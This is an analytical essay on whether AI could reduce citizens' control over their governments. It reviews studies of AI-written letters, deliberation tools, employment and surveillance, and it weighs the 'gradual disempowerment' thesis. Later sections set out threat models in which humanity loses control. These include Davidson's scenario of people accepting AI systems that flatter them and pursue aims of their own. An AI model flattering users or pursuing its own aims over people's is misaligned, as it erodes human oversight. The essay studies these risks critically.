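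There is also no good estimate of the effect of fake recordings and videos. George and Klaus's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites Romania, where a court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after a Russian operation that reportedly used AI among other tools. The annulment was a real consequence, but we cannot tell from it how many voters the operation persuaded or how much AI contributed.

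Chatbots might also make voters better informed by making information easier to get, which would ease the problem Downs described. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a voting-advice chatbot mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterwards, with a median answer of 5 out of 7, though this was their own impression. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour, warned NPR that a chatbot may reinforce what users already think, so that they leave "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

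### Messages to government

Legislators and their staff rely on letters to judge what constituents want, and AI has made letters almost effortless to write. To test whether legislators would notice, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 35,000 emails to some 7,200 American state legislators in 2020. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the others. On three of six issues, legislators replied to both kinds at about the same rate. On the other three, they replied to the AI's emails about 2 percentage points less often. Current models write far better, so legislators are unlikely to have become better at spotting AI-written emails from the text alone.

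The best evidence on volume comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues used statistical traces of AI to estimate that it had helped write about 18 percent of the complaint text by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. Most of these complaints are about a bank or a debt collector, not a law, and there is no comparable count for letters to legislators.

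Organised campaigns have used AI too. In 2025 the air-quality agency for greater Los Angeles received more than 20,000 comments against its plan to phase out gas heaters, and its board narrowly rejected the plan. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the comments came through an advocacy platform that uses AI. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some said they had not written to it. The comments may have swayed the board, but gas interests and local politicians also opposed the plan, so nobody can say whether it would have passed without the comments.

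Mass fakery existed before these AI tools. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments that the Federal Communications Commission received on internet regulation in 2017 were fake. AI can now word every comment differently, which removes the easiest way to detect such a campaign.

That could weaken a signal that has helped ordinary people, as with the phone calls to Michigan legislators. If officials cannot tell whether 500 letters came from 500 worried parents or from one consultant, they have good reason to give all of them less weight. Researchers have not yet established how much officials are already doing this.

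Most people use AI to deal with the state more than to lobby it. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5 percent of users' messages on political subjects, a category that includes taxes, courts and public services. Help with a form can matter a great deal to someone who would otherwise have given up on a benefit the law already provides, but it gives that person no more say over the law. Even the practical gains are hard to see so far. In a 2025 survey that George and Klaus report, 4 percent of Californians said AI had significantly improved their access to public services, and 37 percent did not know.

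### Deliberation and consultation

The best-known trial of AI as a mediator is *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. In small groups, British participants each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the broadest appeal. Members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system wrote a new version.

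The trials involved more than 5,000 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The human mediators were other participants with a cash incentive, so professionals might have done better. No policy changed as a result, because no government had agreed to act on the statements.

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an AI assistant that suggested more constructive ways to phrase messages in an argument about politics. When one person had the assistant, their partner thought better of the conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their policy positions stayed the same.

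The clearest case of an AI-assisted consultation preceding a change in the law comes from Taiwan. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers, then brought together about 450 people online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used faked images of celebrities. They talked in groups of about ten while AI transcribed and summarised the discussions. Participants strongly supported making platforms verify advertisers and share responsibility for victims' losses. In July, parliament passed a law with rules of this kind.

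The government already wanted to act and the public was angry about the scams, so we can't assume the AI caused the result. The ministry had also chosen the question and invited the participants. The AI made it easier to hear from hundreds of people at once, but their influence depended on officials who were willing to listen. To know how much influence they had, we would need a consultation whose results contradicted the government's plans.

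Other governments use AI mainly to read what people send in. George and Klaus describe Engaged California, a state programme that uses Claude and other tools to make sense of residents' contributions. Britain tested its Consult tool on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and reported in 2025 that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials. Such tools save officials time, but they give the public no additional influence if officials would have reached the same conclusions without them.

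AI could have a larger effect through citizen initiatives. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that AI will make it cheap to draft initiatives, find likely signatories and campaign. He also fears that AI will drown out public debate with fake supporters. His argument is a forecast, and its main example is a hypothetical referendum in 2029.

### Whether states need their people less

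States still depend heavily on taxing work. In the average OECD country, personal income tax and social security contributions each bring in about a quarter of tax revenue, and their combined share has stayed near half for decades. Labour's share is somewhat lower because some income tax falls on investments. In the United States, individual income taxes made up 51 percent of federal revenue in fiscal year 2025, payroll taxes 33 percent and corporate income taxes 9 percent, according to the Congressional Budget Office. These figures don't show a shift away from taxing people.

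AI may have begun to affect who gets hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such fall. Rising interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies could explain some of the decline, but the decline remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firms.

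A Danish study, by contrast, found essentially no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Both studies could be right, since a company can stop recruiting beginners without changing other workers' pay. The data in both are too old to cover the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

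Forecasts of job losses are much less certain than the findings of either study. George and Klaus cite a World Economic Forum projection that 92 million jobs will be lost and 170 million created by 2030. The projection is based largely on employers' expectations, and it includes the effects of ageing populations and the shift to clean energy as well as AI.

Governments employ about 18 percent of workers in OECD countries, and many of these workers now use AI. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy Ernst & Young, 64 percent of American federal employees said they used an AI application daily or several times a week, as did 51 percent of state and local employees. When Britain gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant, they estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. One department's evaluation of a similar tool found no firm evidence that such savings made staff more productive. The US federal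 workforce shrank by roughly 300,000 in 2025, mainly because the Trump administration offered workers money to leave and dismissed others, not because software had taken over their work.

Policing has produced the most direct evidence that AI can weaken citizens' implicit control. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, combined Chinese government contracts with records of local unrest. It found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests. People are more likely to protest on fine days, so the researchers used the weather to test whether the technology worked. Fine weather led to fewer protests in places that had bought more of it than in places that had bought less. Those places may also have tightened control in other ways, but the result is consistent with the concern that surveillance makes it harder for people to act together.

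Facial recognition helps the police find people but does not necessarily replace officers. Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a New Hampshire police department in 2024 and found that even software that drafted reports from body-camera recordings did not save officers any time.

A US Army corps has reported a much larger saving from using AI to help choose targets. According to Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), the corps estimated that about 20 people could match the output of a unit that had needed some 2,000 during the Iraq war. The corps based its estimate on exercises, and the estimate covers only one kind of staff work. The corps also needs people to repair vehicles and hold ground.

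Demand for soldiers has been rising in Europe. Denmark extended conscription to women in 2025, Croatia brought back compulsory training, and Germany plans to expand its forces from about 180,000 to 260,000 by the mid-2030s. Ukraine has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, and its drones do much of the killing at the front. It still ran so short of soldiers in 2024 that it lowered the minimum age for conscription into combat from 27 to 25.

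## What a weak baseline implies for arguments about AI

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, is about what would happen to popular control if AI could do nearly all the work of taxpayers, clerks and soldiers better and more cheaply than people can. Governments still need those people, so nothing researchers have measured so far can show whether the paper is right.

### How a state could stop serving its citizens

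The argument about states starts from the claim that governments now serve their people fairly well, partly because people vote and partly because states depend on human labour and thinking. AI that outcompetes people would end that dependence, and Kulveit and colleagues think it would also make voting less effective. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented, and AI would give it new ways to influence what they think. Companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of that money lobbying against limits on AI, which would increase their profits further.

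This can happen without any AI disobeying anyone. Agencies and companies hand work to AI because AI does it better, and those that refuse fall behind.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that voters might hear every politician promise to protect jobs and keep people in charge, but no party could slow automation without falling behind other countries. Voters would replace one government with another and get much the same policy. He added that governments don't let people vote on matters they consider important enough, and that nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. Swiss voters did reject a ban on nuclear weapons in 1962, but none of the countries that built them asked its voters first.

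Duvenaud also expects repression. People with jobs can't block roads all day, but if 30 or 40 percent of the population had nothing else to do and had AI to help them organise, he thinks no state could survive the kinds of protest that democracies now tolerate. Governments would also lose a practical reason to let people move around freely, because people would no longer have to get to work. Wiblin pointed out a tension, since people would be losing their power just as they became better at making trouble. Duvenaud agreed, and said the trouble would provoke the crackdown. Whether the crackdown worked would depend on who or what carried it out.

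### Whether there is much control to lose

Some evidence supports the claim that governments serve people fairly well. Over the past few centuries, the human population has grown enormously, and people have become richer and now live longer. At best, this is evidence of congruence between what governments do and what people want, which can exist without people controlling their governments.

Some critics of the thesis therefore reply that most people have little control to lose. They often cite Gilens and Page, who found that ordinary citizens have almost no influence, but that finding did not hold up in Enns's reanalysis. A better version of the objection doesn't rely on statistics. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a company to shut down a data centre and stop running an AI model, they couldn't simply order it to, because the company has legal rights. Even a very large majority would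 need months or years to change the law. Rich people and large companies had most of the power long before AI. On this view, AI continues an old trend, and "disempowerment" is the wrong word because most people never had that power.

The objection is right about speed but overstated. A large majority that cared enough could elect legislators who would change the law, and politicians would have good reason to act before then. In 2026 voters blocked data centres in nearly every local ballot on them, but Congress passed no general law on AI safety. Citizens seem to have real control over AI where the harm is local and they can decide directly, and much less elsewhere.

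The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the low baseline and draws the opposite conclusion. He says that "regular people already don't have much effective sway", and that what they have comes from their ability to strike, rebel, vote a government out or stop turning up for work if it pushes them too far. Even dictators have had to keep their subjects alive and able to work and fight. Mowshowitz thinks existing institutions often do a terrible job of giving people what they want, but that modern economies produce so much that this is good enough. If he is right, people's small influence over ordinary laws matters less than the protection they get from what they could do if pushed too far, which nobody measures and which AI would remove.

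Mowshowitz doubts that people are represented because they pay taxes. He mentions Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign remarks about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote, and many were pensioners.

His critics could reply that pensioners have stayed secure even though the state no longer needs their work. But pensioners live among a larger population that the state does need, including their own children.

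### Whether machines or a few people would take control

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the thesis is mostly right about ordinary people and wrong about humanity as a whole. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he assumes that developers have solved alignment, so AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. If people no longer earned wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who would still be people. If AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied systems could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left.

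Political power would work in a similar way. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If AI were aligned, those people would have honest AI advisers to warn them before they lost control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would all end up powerless. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

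Duvenaud answers, in the interview with Wiblin, that owners have lost control before. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. These cases partly support Davidson, because the power went to other people. The aristocrats also had no advisers who understood the new economy better than its founders did. Mowshowitz argues that owners who insist on checking their AI systems' decisions will lose to owners who don't. Davidson replies that an owner can stop checking and still keep the profits.

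Davidson himself makes the best case against his view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival powers. People buy AI systems that flatter them, and come to think it is fine for those systems to pursue aims of their own. They dismiss anyone who warns them as a snob or a crank. Humanity then loses control because most people no longer want it. This is close to the form of power Lukes described, in which people's wishes change so that no conflict arises, except that here nobody has to plan the change.

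This dispute matters less to most citizens than it seems to. A nurse who has no say over her government is in much the same position whether an AI system or a dozen executives run it. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If the danger is AI itself, the remedy is to keep people in charge of decisions, but if the danger is a small group of people, limiting AI's role could leave that group's power untouched. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, because people are often selfish and incompetent, but that reassures the nurse only if the AI works for her.

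Rose Hadshar, Davidson's colleague, described to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours how elections could continue but stop mattering. In her scenario, small groups within the parties choose the candidates, using AI systems biased towards the technology companies that run those systems. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best state benefits. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what to invest in. A researcher who compared opinion with policy in such a country might find a close match, because voters would get the benefits they voted for and nobody would ask them about foreign policy or investment.

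Her interviewer objected that this is nothing new, since large companies already influence politics and earlier waves of automation also made factory owners rich. Hadshar agreed that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only the moderate concentration of power that history has seen before. She is worried about AI that can do almost any job. She argues that everyone now has their own labour to offer, which she calls "nonseizable", and that anyone who wants to run Amazon or invade a country needs many willing people. Her first point is too strong, because slaveholders did seize other people's labour. Her second point holds up better, because even slaveholders needed willing people to serve as patrols and overseers, and AI could remove the need for them too.

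### Whether democracy depends on industrial conditions

Duvenaud calls liberal democracy an "aberration" that arose because countries with educated, free citizens had stronger economies and armies. In Drago's earlier essay, *The Intelligence Curse*, the writer Rudolf Laine similarly says that the interests of states and people have been "unusually aligned" since the Industrial Revolution. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* (2026) adds that factories brought workers together in cities, where they could organise, and made strikes expensive for everyone else. If these arguments are right, today's level of popular control is a poor guide to the future, even if it is high, because the conditions that produced it may not last.

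The political scientist Carles Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, also ties democracy to industrial conditions but explains the link differently. In his account, democracy survives when the losers of an election would rather accept the result than fight to overturn it. Their choice depends mainly on how unequal incomes are, how rich the country is and how hard it is to stop people from voting.

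The first factories employed unskilled workers on low wages, which raised inequality. Only well-off men could vote at the time. Assembly lines later needed more skilled workers, and wages rose. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, fell from around 0.5 in the late nineteenth century to about 0.3 in the mid-twentieth. As inequality fell, the rich had less to fear from poor voters. After the Second World War, 75 percent of the most developed fifth of countries were democracies, compared with 9 percent of the least developed two-fifths.

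These accounts lead to different forecasts. If democracy lasts only while the state needs people's work, full automation would undermine it however well people lived. If Boix is right, growth could help save it. An owner who earns $1 million a year and pays 40 percent in tax keeps $600,000. If automation raises the owner's income to $10 million and voters raise the tax to 70 percent, the owner keeps $3 million, five times as much, and may see little reason to risk a coup.

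Boix therefore expects rich democracies to have a fair chance of adapting, because parties that want to win elections must respond to people who lose their jobs. He thinks poorer countries are in more danger. If robots remove the advantage of cheap labour, companies may move their factories back to rich countries, and poorer ones would lose the growth that has helped others become stable democracies. AI may also make it cheaper for any government to watch and repress its opponents.

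Boix thought in 2021 that AI would most likely leave high-skilled people with jobs, but that assumption is now much less safe. He also notes that owners accept democracy more easily when they can move their wealth out of a government's reach. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and increased investment in fixed assets, giving technology companies more reason to try to control their regulators. A company cannot easily move a data centre, so by Boix's reasoning its owners have more to fear from voters and more reason to keep them from deciding.

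### Governments that live on AI revenue

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the most economic version of the argument that states need their people. They argue that governments build schools and fair courts largely because these make citizens more productive, and productive citizens pay more tax. Oil states can get their money from oil instead. If AI did most of the work, every state could get its money from AI companies in the same way. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody with money would have a reason to pay for schools.

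Drago and Laine think AI could be worse than oil in several ways. Oil states still need people in their armies and offices, and most will eventually need other sources of income. AI could replace the soldiers and officials too, and it won't run out. A country that taxed AI companies heavily to support its people could also fall behind competitors that did not.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* makes the same comparison and states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine's own evidence contradicts this for Oman. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year, and each had a single autocrat in power for decades. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010,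 while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so the need for taxes cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think rulers' policies depend on the threats they see to their power. A ruler who fears a revolt may spend money on clinics to win support, while one who feels safe may keep it. This makes the comparison with AI more worrying in one respect, because AI could reduce the threat of revolt as well as the need for taxes. It also means the source of a state's money does not determine how its people live.

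Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. They put oil's share at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining's share at about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But this measure would be a poor warning sign on its own, because Norway and Congo have similar shares and treat their citizens very differently.

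Drago and Laine explain Norway's success by its institutions, which were strong before it found oil. They cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. Smith and Waldner show in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that political scientists still dispute whether, and how much, oil harms democracy. But if Masi and Ricciuti are right, countries with a weak baseline, where citizens already have little control, would have the least protection when AI money arrived.

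AI companies could also get more power over a government than an oil field has, because they can at least threaten to build their next data centre in another country. Dorrell points out in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that a government that relied on taxing a few technology companies might start to answer to them.

### How AI could give citizens more control

A weak baseline leaves plenty of room for improvement. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to self-government has been lack of time. Athenian citizens could govern themselves because they had time, while modern voters have jobs and elect others to govern for them. If AI did most of the work, people could spend their days on public business, provided they could still understand the systems they used for it.

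This would make it easier for voters to find the time to inform themselves, and Downs thought the time required kept them ignorant. But Athenian men had free time partly because slaves and women, who had no vote, did much of the work. Athens therefore shows what people with power can do with free time, but it doesn't show that free time brings power. Duvenaud's unemployed protesters have just as much free time and little power.

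AI could also make political skills cheaper. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) argues that AI helps everyone, good or bad, to pursue the goals they already had. A candidate with little money could use it to make advertisements and talk to voters, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to write convincing lies in a language its staff don't speak. Whether this makes influence more equal depends on who gains more. If AI cuts the cost of a campaign from $1 million to $10,000, more people can afford one, but someone with $1 million can now run a hundred. The poorer candidate gains most if voters have limited attention and the hundredth campaign adds almost nothing.

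Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. It could read every bill and tell its user about any clause that would cost them money, which would weaken the advantage that organised groups have on issues that get little public attention. The user would still have to trust the company that made the system, and legislators would still need a reason to listen to citizens.

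Two economists think AI could turn out well, but neither predicts that it will. *Could AI Help Remake Liberal Democracy* (2026) describes a new book by Daron Acemoglu, who argues that AI could either worsen the economic divisions behind today's political troubles or spread prosperity widely, depending on how people develop and use it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks AI could bring unprecedented freedom, but focuses on the risk that AI will concentrate the economy so much that democratic institutions break.

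### Why low influence today does not limit the loss

The formula for congruence, C = a + (1 − a)w, shows why people with little influence can still have a lot to lose.

In a hypothetical society, elites and the majority agree on 70 percent of issues (*a* = 0.7), and the majority wins a third of the rest (*w* = 1/3), so it gets its way 80 percent of the time. The table shows what happens if the majority loses its influence, if elites' interests move away from everyone else's, or both.

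| Issues on which elites and the majority agree | Majority wins a third of disputes | Majority wins no disputes | What influence is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

A researcher who measured influence perfectly in this society today would find it worth 10 points. But most of what the majority gets in the top row comes from elites wanting the same things as the majority, and that can change. If AI made elites want different things and also removed the majority's influence, the majority would lose 40 points.

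Influence also becomes more valuable when agreement falls, as the last column shows, so its value is easy to underestimate while agreement is high. When agreement falls, the majority loses 20 points if it still has its influence, and 30 if its influence is already gone.

Agreement between elites and ordinary citizens could fall because elites often support things for their own reasons. A factory owner and a parent may both want good schools, the owner to get skilled workers and the parent for the child's sake. If robots ran the factory, only the parent would still want good schools. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people might live in comfort for a long time while the machine economy grew. He expects the danger to come later, when land or energy becomes scarce and a government asks why a few people should have an acre that could support millions of digital minds.

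Elites could also become more generous. If the economy grew to 100 times its current size and the population stayed the same, giving everyone today's average income would cost only 1 percent of total income. Hadshar replies that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them very little. Some rich countries do give substantial aid, but her example still shows that low cost alone doesn't make people generous.

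### Four baselines and four verdicts

Arguments about AI and democracy often compare the future with different baselines. Suppose AI removes the majority's influence in the invented society but elites' interests stay the same, so the majority gets its way 70 percent of the time. The table compares that result with several invented baselines.

| Baseline | Majority gets its way | How the result with AI (70%) compares |
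|---|---|---|
| An ideal democracy | 95% | 25 points short, but 15 of them were missing before AI |
| Today's level | 80% | 10 points lower |
| The trend without AI, if control was declining | 75% | 5 points lower |
| The trend without AI, if control was improving | 85% | 15 points lower |
| The worst outcome that citizens can still block | No percentage | Depends on whether they can still block it |

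The ideal is below 100 percent because, as Scudder and Grillos argued, a good democracy sometimes refuses what the majority wants. Most of the shortfall from this ideal has nothing to do with AI. That is a good reason to fix other problems, such as the secrecy of political spending, but not to stop worrying about AI. Worse, the shortfall can lead people to give up on democracy. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that large technology companies have often presented democracy as "outdated technology" that new inventions should replace. But a system that gives people only part of what they want is still better than one that gives them less.

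Kulveit and colleagues use today's level of citizen influence as their baseline. It is the most natural one for asking what people could lose, but nobody knows what that level is. If the majority's true influence is close to zero, AI can hardly reduce it, and someone who looks only at influence over ordinary laws could fairly conclude that little will change.

The trend without AI is the right baseline for deciding how much to blame on AI, but it is the hardest to estimate. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* lists pressures that would exist without AI, including corporate lobbying and disinformation. The number of people with democratic rights has fallen since 2016, while policy in the American states has become more responsive to public opinion since the 1930s. Some of AI's effects are also already part of the trend, because social media companies have used machine learning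 for more than a decade to choose what people see.

The last baseline is what citizens could stop if they had to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closest to using it. Under its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, people who could still overthrow a bad government are not permanently disempowered.

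AI could improve democracy by one baseline and worsen it by another. Suppose political assistants help ordinary people win half of all disputes instead of a third, which raises the majority's score from 80 to 85 percent. Suppose also that, in the same years, the government replaces most of its police and soldiers with machines that obey the president. Citizens would get more of what they wanted from ordinary laws than they do today, but would be much less able to stop a president who cancelled an election.

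### The power to stop the worst

Studies of ordinary legislation can't measure this power, because they cover only proposals that somebody thought worth making. The 1,779 questions that Gilens collected include no proposal to abolish elections or stop feeding prisoners, so the data can't show whether politicians avoid such ideas for fear of a revolt.

A simple model makes the point. Put policies on a scale from 0, which most citizens want, to 100, the worst they can imagine. Suppose that rulers do whatever they like up to a limit, L, beyond which people would rebel and the police would refuse to stop them:

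**Policy = the smaller of what rulers want and L**

| What rulers want | Policy when the limit is 60 | Policy with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 60 | 90 |

If every proposal in a study resembles the top two rows, rulers get exactly what they want, the slope for public opinion is zero, and a researcher would conclude that citizens have no influence. That would be true of those proposals but not of the country as a whole. If AI removed the limit, the study's results would not change, but citizens would have lost their protection against proposals like the one in the bottom row.

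This power sometimes shows when a leader misjudges the limit. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Citizens and parliamentary staff got in their way, many of the soldiers held back, and within hours lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. No one could have predicted this outcome by comparing opinion polls with South Korean laws.

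Workers have used a smaller version of the same power against automation. Dorrell describes how American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 and won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automation they wanted. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in scripts after striking for nearly five months in 2023. Both groups could impose large costs by stopping work, but they would lose that ability once AI could replace them.

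Because this power is seldom visible, it is easy to exaggerate. The absence of terrible acts in a country doesn't prove that the public is powerful, because the rulers may not have wanted to commit any. France's voters could not stop parliament from taking the vote away from millions of men in 1850, and Black Southerners could not stop their states from taking the vote away from them. Showing that the public has this power requires evidence from cases in which rulers tried to cross the limit, or from what soldiers and officials did when they received an order they thought wrong.

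Researchers could also count how many people have to cooperate before a government can use force, as *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* suggests. If an order to clear a square needs 5,000 police officers, and a fifth of them refuse, the government has a serious problem. If the order needs only 50 technicians, the government can choose them for their loyalty. Even an army of machines needs repairs and supplies, so the number would not soon fall to zero, but it only has to fall far enough for a ruler to fill the remaining jobs with loyal people.

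The power to block extremes also affects when people need to act. Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a sudden coup because people will see it happening and can respond with a better understanding and more capable AI. That is a good argument if people can still force a change when they notice. But ordinary laws might look much the same until people had lost the power to block extremes, so those who waited for the laws to get worse could act too late.
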